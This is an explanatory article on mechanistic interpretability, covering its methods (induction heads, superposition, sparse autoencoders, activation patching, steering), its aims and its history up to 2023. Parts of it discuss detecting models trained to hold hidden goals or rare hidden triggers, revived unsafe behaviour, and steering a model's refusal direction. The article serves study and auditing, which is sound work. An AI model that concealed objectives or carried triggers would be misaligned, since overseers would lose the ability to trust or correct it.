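# Mechanistic interpretability as a research field: its aims, its early conferences and whether understanding is falling behind capability

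## How a neural network is reverse-engineered

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. The field grew out of work on image classifiers in the late 2010s and now deals mostly with the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often compare the work to reverse-engineering software. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened it to turning a compiled program, a file of machine instructions, back into source code that a person can read.

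Comparing a neural network to a compiled program makes the task sound a little easier than it is, because a compiled program once had source code and a neural network never did. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes its interpretability research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its team writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

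### Weights that nobody wrote

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its smallest working part, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output is called its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the results of the previous layer.

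Training sets a neural network's weights. A program starts with random weights, feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The procedure adjusts the weights only to reduce the error and does not specify how the network should make its predictions. Engineers can look up the value of every weight afterwards, but there is no record of what any of them is for.

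Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. The vector begins as a code for the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output},$$

with some rescaling left out. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") consists of neurons of the kind just described and works on each token's vector separately. Attention heads do the moving of information between tokens. At each position a head computes a "query" from the vector there and compares it with a "key" computed at that position and every earlier one. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up, which gives a large number when they point the same way, zero when they stand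 at right angles and a negative number when they point in opposite directions. Where query and key match well, the head copies a lot of information across and adds it to the stream at its own position. To "attend" to a token means no more than this.

Everything enters the stream by addition, so the contribution of a single head or block is a separate term in a sum, which a researcher can measure or remove. This is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to this kind of study. But there are many parts to study, since even GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

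### Features and circuits

The field's basic vocabulary comes from work on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the feature as the unit to study. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "there is a curve here" or, in a language model, "this text is French". It corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron.

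The researchers' main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves, each at its own angle. The evidence was unusually thorough. Images optimised to activate these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle became active. They also worked out a method for detecting curves from the network's weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the result behaved much like the original.

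A feature has proved harder to define in general. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, under which a direction qualifies only if changing it also changes the behaviour connected with the property.

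A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. The curve detectors form a small circuit. Each takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights between them are arranged along a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short arcs line up end to end. Detectors for arcs at the opposite angle have negative weights and suppress it.

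### A circuit worked through: the induction head

If token B directly followed token A earlier in a text, B is a good guess for what comes next when A appears again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the guess would be "sat". Elhage and colleagues found a pair of attention heads that produces this prediction in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* operates at the position of B. It reads the identity of the token one place back, which is A, and writes it into B's residual stream. That position now holds two pieces of information: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
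2. In the second layer, the *induction head* operates at the final A. Its query encodes "A". Its key at each earlier position encodes the token *before* that position, which is what the first head wrote there.
3. The query therefore matches the key at B, and the induction head attends to B.
4. The head reads the identity of B and writes into the stream at the final A a vector that raises the model's score for B as the next token.

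Each key sits one position later than the token it describes. A head that matched A against A directly would attend to the earlier A instead of the B that follows it, which is the useful information. A single layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the later A have no information in common at the start, so an earlier step has to supply it.

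Elhage and colleagues then tested the heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because the tokens were random, a memorised table of which word tends to follow which would be useless. The heads still attended to the right places, so the weights contain a rule that holds for any A and B.

It is less clear how much such a rule explains in a large model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more of a text to go on. They acknowledged that their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. A later experiment, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), replaced the output of every induction head with zeros while models predicted artificial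 sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads at random did little harm. So induction heads matter a great deal on that task, but something else was also helping the largest of the three models. Function vector heads are a rival candidate for the source of in-context learning more broadly, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two types.

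### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This complicates reverse engineering, which would be laborious but straightforward if every neuron stood for one feature. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle common element that could explain this and found none; the neuron responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to read because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

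Elsewhere in the same network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected only cars. The next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that the network was saving space. This idea, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. It is geometrically plausible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

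A small network that stores three features in only two numbers illustrates the drawback of overlap. Each feature has a direction of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The network stores an input by adding the directions of its active features. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying the rectifier.

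| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the other two read −0.5, the rectifier sets them to 0, and the recovery is perfect. With two active, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5, half its true strength. With all three active, the directions cancel and every feature reads 0.

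Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is independently present in one input out of a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. The average squared error is then about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for storing two features at right angles and dropping the third. If each feature is present half the time, 57% of the inputs with any feature contain more than one, and dropping a feature becomes the better choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

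Networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The rectifier was essential, because storing more features than there are dimensions never helps a purely linear version of the network.

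These were toy networks with artificial data, and the researchers who built them called it "very unclear" how much carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because they have other possible causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two: features might sit at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons, or random noise during training might favour spreading each feature over several neurons as a safeguard. Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, and researchers in 2026 are disputing it.

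### Taking activations apart, and testing the parts

A **sparse autoencoder** is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a direction, and ideally each direction is a feature. Given an activation vector *h*, the encoder produces a list of strengths $z_i$, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

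$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, keeps the sum close to the actual activations. Minimizing this error alone would explain little, because a dictionary with more items than dimensions offers countless ways to write the same vector, most of which use many items at once. The second term adds a penalty proportional to the total strength of the items, which favors sums that use only a few. Without the first term, this penalty would drive every strength to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

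Penalizing the *number* of active items would serve the aim more directly, but a count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Penalizing the sum of the strengths tends to make them too low, and several newer designs exist mainly to correct this. One of them drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

A low loss does not guarantee that the dictionary's items are the network's own features. In the example with three directions, the vector for features 1 and 2 together has length 1. Describing it with two separate items adds 2 to the loss, 1 for each item. A single merged item, pointing along their sum, describes it just as exactly and adds only 1, so a dictionary with spare room can lower its loss by merging distinct features. Researchers name each item by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the name is a guess that needs testing.

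**Probing** starts with a property the researcher already has in mind. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read that property from activations. To study tense, for example, the researcher collects activations from past-tense and present-tense sentences, fits the classifier, and checks its accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues stress this limit and add that a complicated probe may be computing the property itself from partial information, so they recommend simple probes and a comparison with probes trained on random representations.

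Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out what it uses, so *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it.

**Activation patching**, the standard intervention, replaces one internal value with its value from another run and measures how much the output changes, for instance in the score of the correct next token. To test the induction circuit, for example, researchers run the model on "A B … A" and separately on "C B … A". They then repeat the first run, but at the position of B they replace the previous-token head's output with its output from the second run. If the account above is right, the key at B now encodes C, the match with the final A fails, and the score for B drops, although the text has not changed. A drop is evidence that the model was using that value. If the score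 doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using it, since large networks often have a second route to the same result.

**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it runs. A common way to get the direction is to average the activations over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Researchers have found a direction of this kind that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Steering provides stronger causal evidence than a probe because it shows that later layers respond to the direction. But the researcher imposes the change, which may be far stronger than anything that occurs in normal use, and Barez and colleagues caution that the refusal direction may not be the only form in which the model represents refusal, or the whole of it.

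## What the field set out to do

Researchers have given at least five reasons for studying the internals of neural networks, and how much of a network they have to understand depends on the reason. How a model continues a repeated phrase can be explained by studying a pair of attention heads, but promising that a model will never deceive its users requires explaining almost everything inside it. Over about three years, the aims stated in the field's founding texts shifted from ones that require little understanding of a network to ones that require nearly complete understanding.

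### Why "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who led interpretability teams at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. He wanted to distinguish his work from saliency maps, then the main way of explaining image classifiers. A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how strongly it affects the classifier's output. For a photograph that the network labels "dog", the map might highlight the snout. The map applies only to that photograph and doesn't show the steps by which the network gets from the snout to the label.

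By 2018 many machine learning researchers distrusted these maps, and some distrusted all interpretability research because of them. Olah has recalled that, shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague remarked on a walk that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider. He used "mechanistic interpretability" for the specific goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. Researchers now use the term much more broadly, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings.

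### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In March 2020 Olah and colleagues set out the programme as three claims, which they called "deliberately speculative". They modelled these on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.

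"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) claimed that **features** are the basic units of neural networks. For this to be true, it must be possible to split a layer's activations into parts that each mean one thing, and those parts must make up most of what the layer represents. A handful of readable neurons would prove little. The evidence came from thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. Some of the more persuasive examples were neurons that nobody had expected, because wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for them than for a dog detector. High-low frequency detectors, for example, respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They puzzled the researchers at first, but turned out to be a sensible way to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The obvious difficulty was polysemantic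 neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The researchers hoped to find a way of "unfolding" them into pure features.

The claim about **circuits** was that weights connect features into computations that people can understand. This requires the weights between two understood features to make sense, and the many small weights left out of the account not to matter much. One example was how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. Over several layers it keeps one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to either. A cruder network could have responded to fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues proposed testing accounts like this by editing a circuit's weights, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change. They had not yet run that test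 on the dog-head circuit.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" also acknowledged that statements about circuits are much smaller than statements about what a whole model does. It predicted that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model down into statements about its circuits. Most of the later hopes for safety depend on that prediction, which was a guess in 2020.

**Universality** is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. To establish it, researchers would have to find the same feature in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights connecting it to other features. Correlated responses are not enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency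 detectors in four well-known vision networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

The circuits programme could survive without universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models, but it would be very different. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and recognise much of each new model on sight. If it is mostly false, they would have to choose a few important models to study and "hope they stop changing every year". Developers now replace their leading models more than once a year, so researchers who start from scratch with each one will usually finish after most people have stopped using it.

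### Recovering source code

Safety was the main argument for studying language models. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations that transformers perform. They worried that developers and users keep discovering what a model can do, including harmful things, years after its training. Reverse engineering might explain known safety problems more systematically, reveal new ones, and perhaps even anticipate the problems of powerful models that did not yet exist. They had achieved far less than this. The models they studied had no MLP blocks, and they called their poor understanding of these blocks "a major weakness".

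Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* matched the parts of a neural network with those of a compiled program as follows.

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| The processor that runs them | The network's architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| A variable | A neuron, or a feature's direction |

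The analogy between networks and software works best as an argument for looking inside a model at all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10<sup>47</sup> different prompts of ten tokens, so nobody can learn what it does by trying them all. Most software also has too many possible inputs to test, but programmers can understand it because the code is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's weights are a finite description too. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which is a lot to read but far fewer than 10<sup>47</sup>.

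The comparison with software works less well here because a network never had source code, so there may be no compact, readable version of it to recover. Olah (2023) replied in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to other researchers, that he wasn't hoping for anything like Python: "The weights are the code." InceptionV1 has a car detector with positive weights from window detectors at the top and wheel detectors at the bottom, and in his view there is no simpler account of it. This is convincing for one car detector, but it implies that a full account of a network could be nearly as long as the network itself. Olah suspected that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

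The comparison between programs and neural networks is also weak when it comes to memory. Programs usually keep each variable in its own bytes, partly because the hardware handles such layouts more efficiently. The activation function similarly encourages a network to line up its features with its neurons, because it acts on one neuron at a time. But polysemantic neurons show that this alignment is only partial. Olah compared the result to reading "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are.

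Unlike variables in a program, features also have no settled definition. In his 2023 talk, Olah didn't want to define a feature as a property that humans understand, because a network may represent things people have no concept for. He considered such confusion normal, even productive, in a young science. But without a settled definition, it is difficult to tell when a list of features is complete, and his most ambitious safety proposal needs a complete list.

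### From a foundation to a guarantee

Three months after the talk, Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why he started with such small pieces when the questions people care about are so large. His reason was that it is easy to find evidence for a wrong idea about a network. Suppose a vision model has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. Together, the earlier detectors predict a dog head very well, so a probe trained on their layer will find a "dog detector" where the network has not yet built one. Careful work on features and circuits would provide what Olah called an "epistemic foundation", a level at which researchers can check any larger claim. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms and programmers rarely write machine code, but both can fall back on them in a dispute.

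Language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, so Olah did not expect anyone to understand a large model one feature at a time. He hoped the features would turn out to be organised. He and his colleagues had already seen families of neurons that differ in one or two respects, such as neurons for a particular word in a particular language. If such structure proved too weak to help, AI systems might have to do the analysis. Olah accepted that possibility somewhat reluctantly, because people would then have to decide whether to trust the system doing the auditing.

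Olah's goal for safety was to support statements such as "this model will never lie". In the talk he had given the general form: in every situation the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X. This is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in the tests, whereas results in machine learning are usually averages over typical inputs. Olah proposed listing all of a model's features and showing that none of them takes part in deliberately doing X, supported by an analysis of the circuits. Superposition would have to be solved for the list to be complete, and the methods would have to work on very large models. He was more worried about superposition. He called the whole idea a "north star" with "a significant chance of not working".

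He also had a motive unrelated to safety. He thought neural networks were full of beautiful structure worth studying for its own sake, and that researchers in a young field would learn more by following their curiosity than by reasoning backwards from safety goals.

Later texts set different aims. Bereska and Gavves kept the most ambitious version in 2024, writing that the field aims to "completely specify" a network's computation, possibly as pseudocode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review by researchers from many institutions, lists more practical goals, including monitoring, auditing and controlling models and predicting their behaviour, alongside scientific questions. It also distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components, describe what each one does and then test the descriptions.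 In concept-based work, they start with a role, such as representing whether a statement is true, and look for the components that fill it. This is quicker, but researchers can only find roles that somebody has thought of.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a stricter definition, under which an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the model itself, refers to things present in it, traces causes and could be shown to be false. The last condition is the most useful for judging progress, because anyone who claims success must say what result would have counted as failure.

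### Five aims and what each would take

**Scientific understanding** is the least demanding of the field's aims. A claim about a circuit succeeds when it survives a test that could have refuted it, such as predicting the effect of a change to the weights before anyone runs the altered network. The rest of the network can remain unexplained. Similarly, Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawings of cells were a discovery, although nobody had a theory of cells until much later.

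A method for finding a known kind of fault, such as a hidden goal, must work on cases where somebody else already knows the answer. Barez and colleagues describe one test in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. A good method would find planted faults more often than the alternatives and raise few false alarms on models without such faults.

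A search can find a fault in a model after examining only a small share of its features. Suppose it has examined a random tenth of them, and that any feature involved in the fault would reveal it. If 20 features are involved, the chance that the search has found at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. Once investigators have confirmed the finding, they don't need to examine the remaining features to establish the fault.

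**Showing that a fault is absent** takes much higher coverage. If the fault might depend on a single feature, the same search has a 90% chance of missing it, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no fault. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99% coverage, and in a model with ten million features the remaining 1% is still 100,000 features. These figures also generously assume a random search. Olah worried particularly about a feature that is active very rarely but makes the model behave completely differently when it is. A hidden trigger would fit that description, and such a feature is easy to leave off the list.

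Success here would mean a list of features, good evidence that the list is complete, an account of how the features interact, and a demonstration that no combination of them produces the fault on any input. Even the curve detectors, which are among the most closely studied neurons, do not meet this standard. Olah and colleagues had seven lines of evidence for what those neurons detect and still could not fully rule out a rare second use.

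Testing behaviour does not avoid the problem. If one prompt in a million sets off a fault, a million random tests will miss it about 37% of the time, and an attacker can choose a trigger that random testing would practically never produce. A model's reports about itself also cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, as Barez and colleagues point out. Narrower claims of absence are more realistic. To show that a model does not use an applicant's sex when it assesses a loan, investigators need to account for every route from that information to the decision, which is much less than the whole network.

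One of the field's aims was to predict how models behave in new situations. To show that they could, researchers would have to write down forecasts beforehand for inputs unlike those they used to build their account, and the forecasts would have to be more accurate than ones based on past behaviour alone. Elhage and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tested induction heads on random tokens. Olah had a larger goal in mind, which he illustrated with the ideal gas law. The law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen takes a finer-grained theory. A forecaster needs to understand every mechanism that has a large effect in the new situation. It is hard to know which those are, because a mechanism that was inactive in all the earlier situations may become active in the new one.

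**Repairing a model** requires understanding what causes the fault and what else uses the same parts. A repair succeeds if the fault stays away when users word their requests differently, the model's other abilities are intact, and later training does not bring the fault back. The last condition is hard to meet because, according to research that Barez and colleagues review, safety training often suppresses a behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and further training on an unrelated task can then revive the behaviour. Engineers can check all three conditions by measuring the model before and after the change, so repair is the easiest of the practical aims to verify. However, a successful repair is only weak evidence that the explanation behind it was right.

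### Six research orientations

By November 2026 these aims had grown into separate research programmes. Barez and colleagues describe six orientations, which a single project can combine. Only one of them, ambitious interpretability, is still defined by the goal of explaining a network completely.

- *Pragmatic interpretability* chooses measurable tasks on current models that stand in for future safety problems, and accepts any method that does well on them, including methods that ignore the model's internals.
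- *Ambitious interpretability* tries to reverse-engineer the whole model, on the view that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden faults.
- *Developmental interpretability* studies the training process for stages and sudden transitions that explain how a network's mechanisms form.
- *Interpretability across time* also studies training, but with the aim of forecasting bad behaviour and preventing it from developing.
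- *Introspective interpretability* uses the model as its own explainer, often after training it to report accurately on its internal workings.
- *Automated interpretability* hands the discovery and description of features and circuits to AI systems, because large models have far too many for people to examine.

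## How the field formed outside academic venues, 2018 to 2023

When Olah's team turned from image classifiers to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, had already been studying the insides of language models for about five years. They had their own workshop and a large literature, which many of the newcomers didn't know. The newcomers published on a company website and on internet forums, where few NLP researchers looked, and the two groups worked on similar problems with little contact until about 2023.

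### The workshop that already existed

The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in November 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in natural language processing. Many researchers in the area had previously struggled to find an audience. In July 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis".

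Mechanistic interpretability researchers today would recognize much of what these researchers did. They trained probes to read grammatical information from activations, looked for neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax, and examined which words each attention head attends to. They also found that in badly designed experiments, probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained network, so they introduced stricter baselines and simpler probes. "Attention is not Explanation" (2019) questioned whether the words a model attends to explain its output, and Wiegreffe co-wrote a reply called "Attention is not not Explanation".

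Vision researchers had little reason to follow this work, because machine learning at the time focused mostly on images. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. The study of circuits was a real change for vision researchers, who mostly relied on saliency maps, but much less of one for language researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe its goals and methods in language as a direct continuation of what NLP researchers were already doing.

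### A company website and the forums

The original Circuits articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 on Distill, an online journal built around interactive diagrams. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and started a successor on their own website in December 2021. No journal or conference decided what went on the site, and the team used it to share unfinished work. In the May 2023 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, they asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". They included some points because they never expected to write a paper about them. Informal notes could still contain important work. The same issue had a note on using dictionary learning to attack superposition, the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

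Most other researchers in the new community posted on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people concerned about AI risk, or talked in Slack and Discord groups. Until mid-2023 they rarely published in academic venues or posted preprints. When Olah released *Interpretability Dreams* on 24 May 2023, a LessWrong user copied its introduction and table of contents to the forum, and readers discussed it in the comments.

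Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, wrote a popular guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. In it, he defined dozens of terms and repeatedly warned that the ideas behind them, including "feature" and "circuit", were fuzzy. He advised readers who couldn't find a term to try Google or the Alignment Forum. By February 2023 he was doing independent research and producing teaching material to help build the field, as he discussed on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. In April 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists.

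Many of the people who used these guides came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had read arguments that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Many entered the field through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and about a fifth of the projects were on mechanistic interpretability. Fellows trained remotely for four weeks, then did research in Berkeley for eight, with an optional four-month extension, so they could start working on the subject within weeks instead of applying for a doctorate. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money, gave millions of dollars in research grants.

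The field grew quickly as a result. In a 2025 interview with Nanda, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with close ties to the same movement, estimated that the field had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years.

### Whether to publish at all

For most people, posting on a forum was quicker than writing a paper. But in the spring of 2023, some argued that researchers should keep some of their work private. They worried that a better understanding of neural networks would also help developers build more powerful ones.

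In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares praised the research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers learned something that could significantly advance AI capabilities, he wanted them to share it only within a network of people committed to not using it that way. He acknowledged that secrecy would slow the research. He said he mainly wanted to keep it acceptable to say that there was a trade-off.

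On 21 April, about two weeks before the MIT conference, Hobbhahn and Chan examined the argument in more detail in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Foundational findings help people understand neural networks better, which often suggests new ways to make them more capable. If developers can use a finding more easily than safety researchers can, publishing it could do more harm than good. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer and that researchers should weigh the benefits and harms of publishing each piece of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post as an example of advocacy against publication, which makes it sound more one-sided than it was.

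Readers of the post disagreed too. One commented that capabilities seem easier to improve than to understand, and that far more people have an incentive to improve them. This commenter preferred to recruit researchers through workshops "where you choose who to invite". Another saw no reason for special caution about interpretability, since anyone in any field can hold back a result that they strongly suspect will advance capabilities.

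If Soares was right, success in interpretability could widen the gap between capability and understanding, even though the research was meant to close it. But keeping work away from academic reviewers made it harder to find out when a result was wrong, or when someone else had published it years before.

### Olah's talk in San Francisco, February 2023

Meanwhile, some researchers in the new community tried to reach a wider audience. In February 2023, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University held a two-day workshop on AI alignment in San Francisco for 80 prominent machine learning researchers. The speakers included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ellie Pavlick, an NLP researcher who compared the concepts in neural networks with those of humans. The organisers later put recordings and transcripts online.

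In a talk on 26 February, Olah guessed that quite a few people in the room thought interpretability research was worthless, and offered to discuss their doubts afterwards. He also wanted to recruit them. He said that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would "rise or fall" with superposition, and that superposition was a good problem for people without much computing power. It had rich mathematics, including a close connection to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than seem necessary.

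During questions, Olah gave two reasons why superposition is worse in language models than in vision models. First, features of language are rarer. A single photograph contains many vertical edges, but his own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens, or less often. Features this rare can overlap with little harm. Second, language has far more concepts worth representing, and their usefulness falls off slowly from the most useful to the least. A network with a limited number of neurons therefore benefits a lot from representing more of them.

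Olah was more hopeful about scaling the work up to large models. He thought that AI systems might do some of the analysis, that recurring patterns might simplify it, and that networks might be organised into modules. His evidence for modules came from vision models. The designers of a well-known 2012 image classifier had split it between two processors that exchanged information only at some layers. In the first layer, one half specialised in black-and-white edges and the other in colour. Olah and his colleagues later found similar groupings in networks that nobody had split. He admitted that the groupings were much weaker in the later layers of vision models and that he had not seen them in language models, but he suspected that superposition was hiding them. If so, solving superposition would also make large models easier to study. He called this a guess, though it was one of the things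 he was most optimistic about.

Olah also told the audience that he had a much easier job than a neuroscientist. He could record every neuron as often as he liked without damaging anything, look up the strength of every connection, and give a colleague an exact copy of the network.

### The MIT conference of May 2023

About ten weeks later, MIT hosted a meeting with the comparison to neuroscience in its title. The registration form, *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*, describes an "AI conference on mechanistic interpretability" on 6–7 May. It does not state the year, but it lists 6 May as a Saturday, which fits 2023. The programme was scheduled to run from 9 a.m. on Saturday to 6 p.m. on Sunday.

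The event was generously funded. Participants could request a hotel room and travel expenses, and the organisers offered to print accepted posters for free. They were also tentatively planning a dinner cruise in Boston Harbor on the Saturday and would cover participants' costs. The form does not list an organiser, a funder, any speakers or the expected attendance. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who count the event among meetings of the mechanistic interpretability community, note that its speakers included established NLP interpretability researchers.

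They also call it invite-only. The form does not include this condition and asks people who want to register to fill it in. The two accounts are compatible, since the organisers could have sent the link only to people they had invited. The organisers also asked for each person's role and affiliation, which would have let them choose among applicants.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about the risks of advanced AI since the 2000s, gave a talk on the second day. His argument, summarised in *Provably Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2023), began with how little time he thought was left. He cited forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, that a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2026 and a version that could control robots in 2031. Superintelligence would follow six months after AGI. He also said that half of AI researchers saw more than a 10%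 chance that uncontrolled AGI would cause human extinction.

Omohundro considered existing alignment methods very important but too "soft" because, unlike a mathematical proof, they could not guarantee safety against an adversary looking for weaknesses. AI systems were also getting better at finding proofs. One from Meta had proved 82.6% of a held-out test set of theorems from Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. Omohundro therefore proposed surrounding advanced AI with "proven contracts" as guardrails, and described some of the difficulties.

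A proof covers every case, which is an advantage over the worst-case claims that Olah hoped to make by checking a list of features. But it applies only to a precisely stated property of a correctly described system. "The model never deceives anyone", for example, is much harder to state mathematically than "the network's output never exceeds 1". Guardrails may avoid part of this difficulty because they restrict what an AI system can do without requiring anyone to understand its reasoning. To that extent, Omohundro's plan was an alternative to interpretability as well as an application of it.

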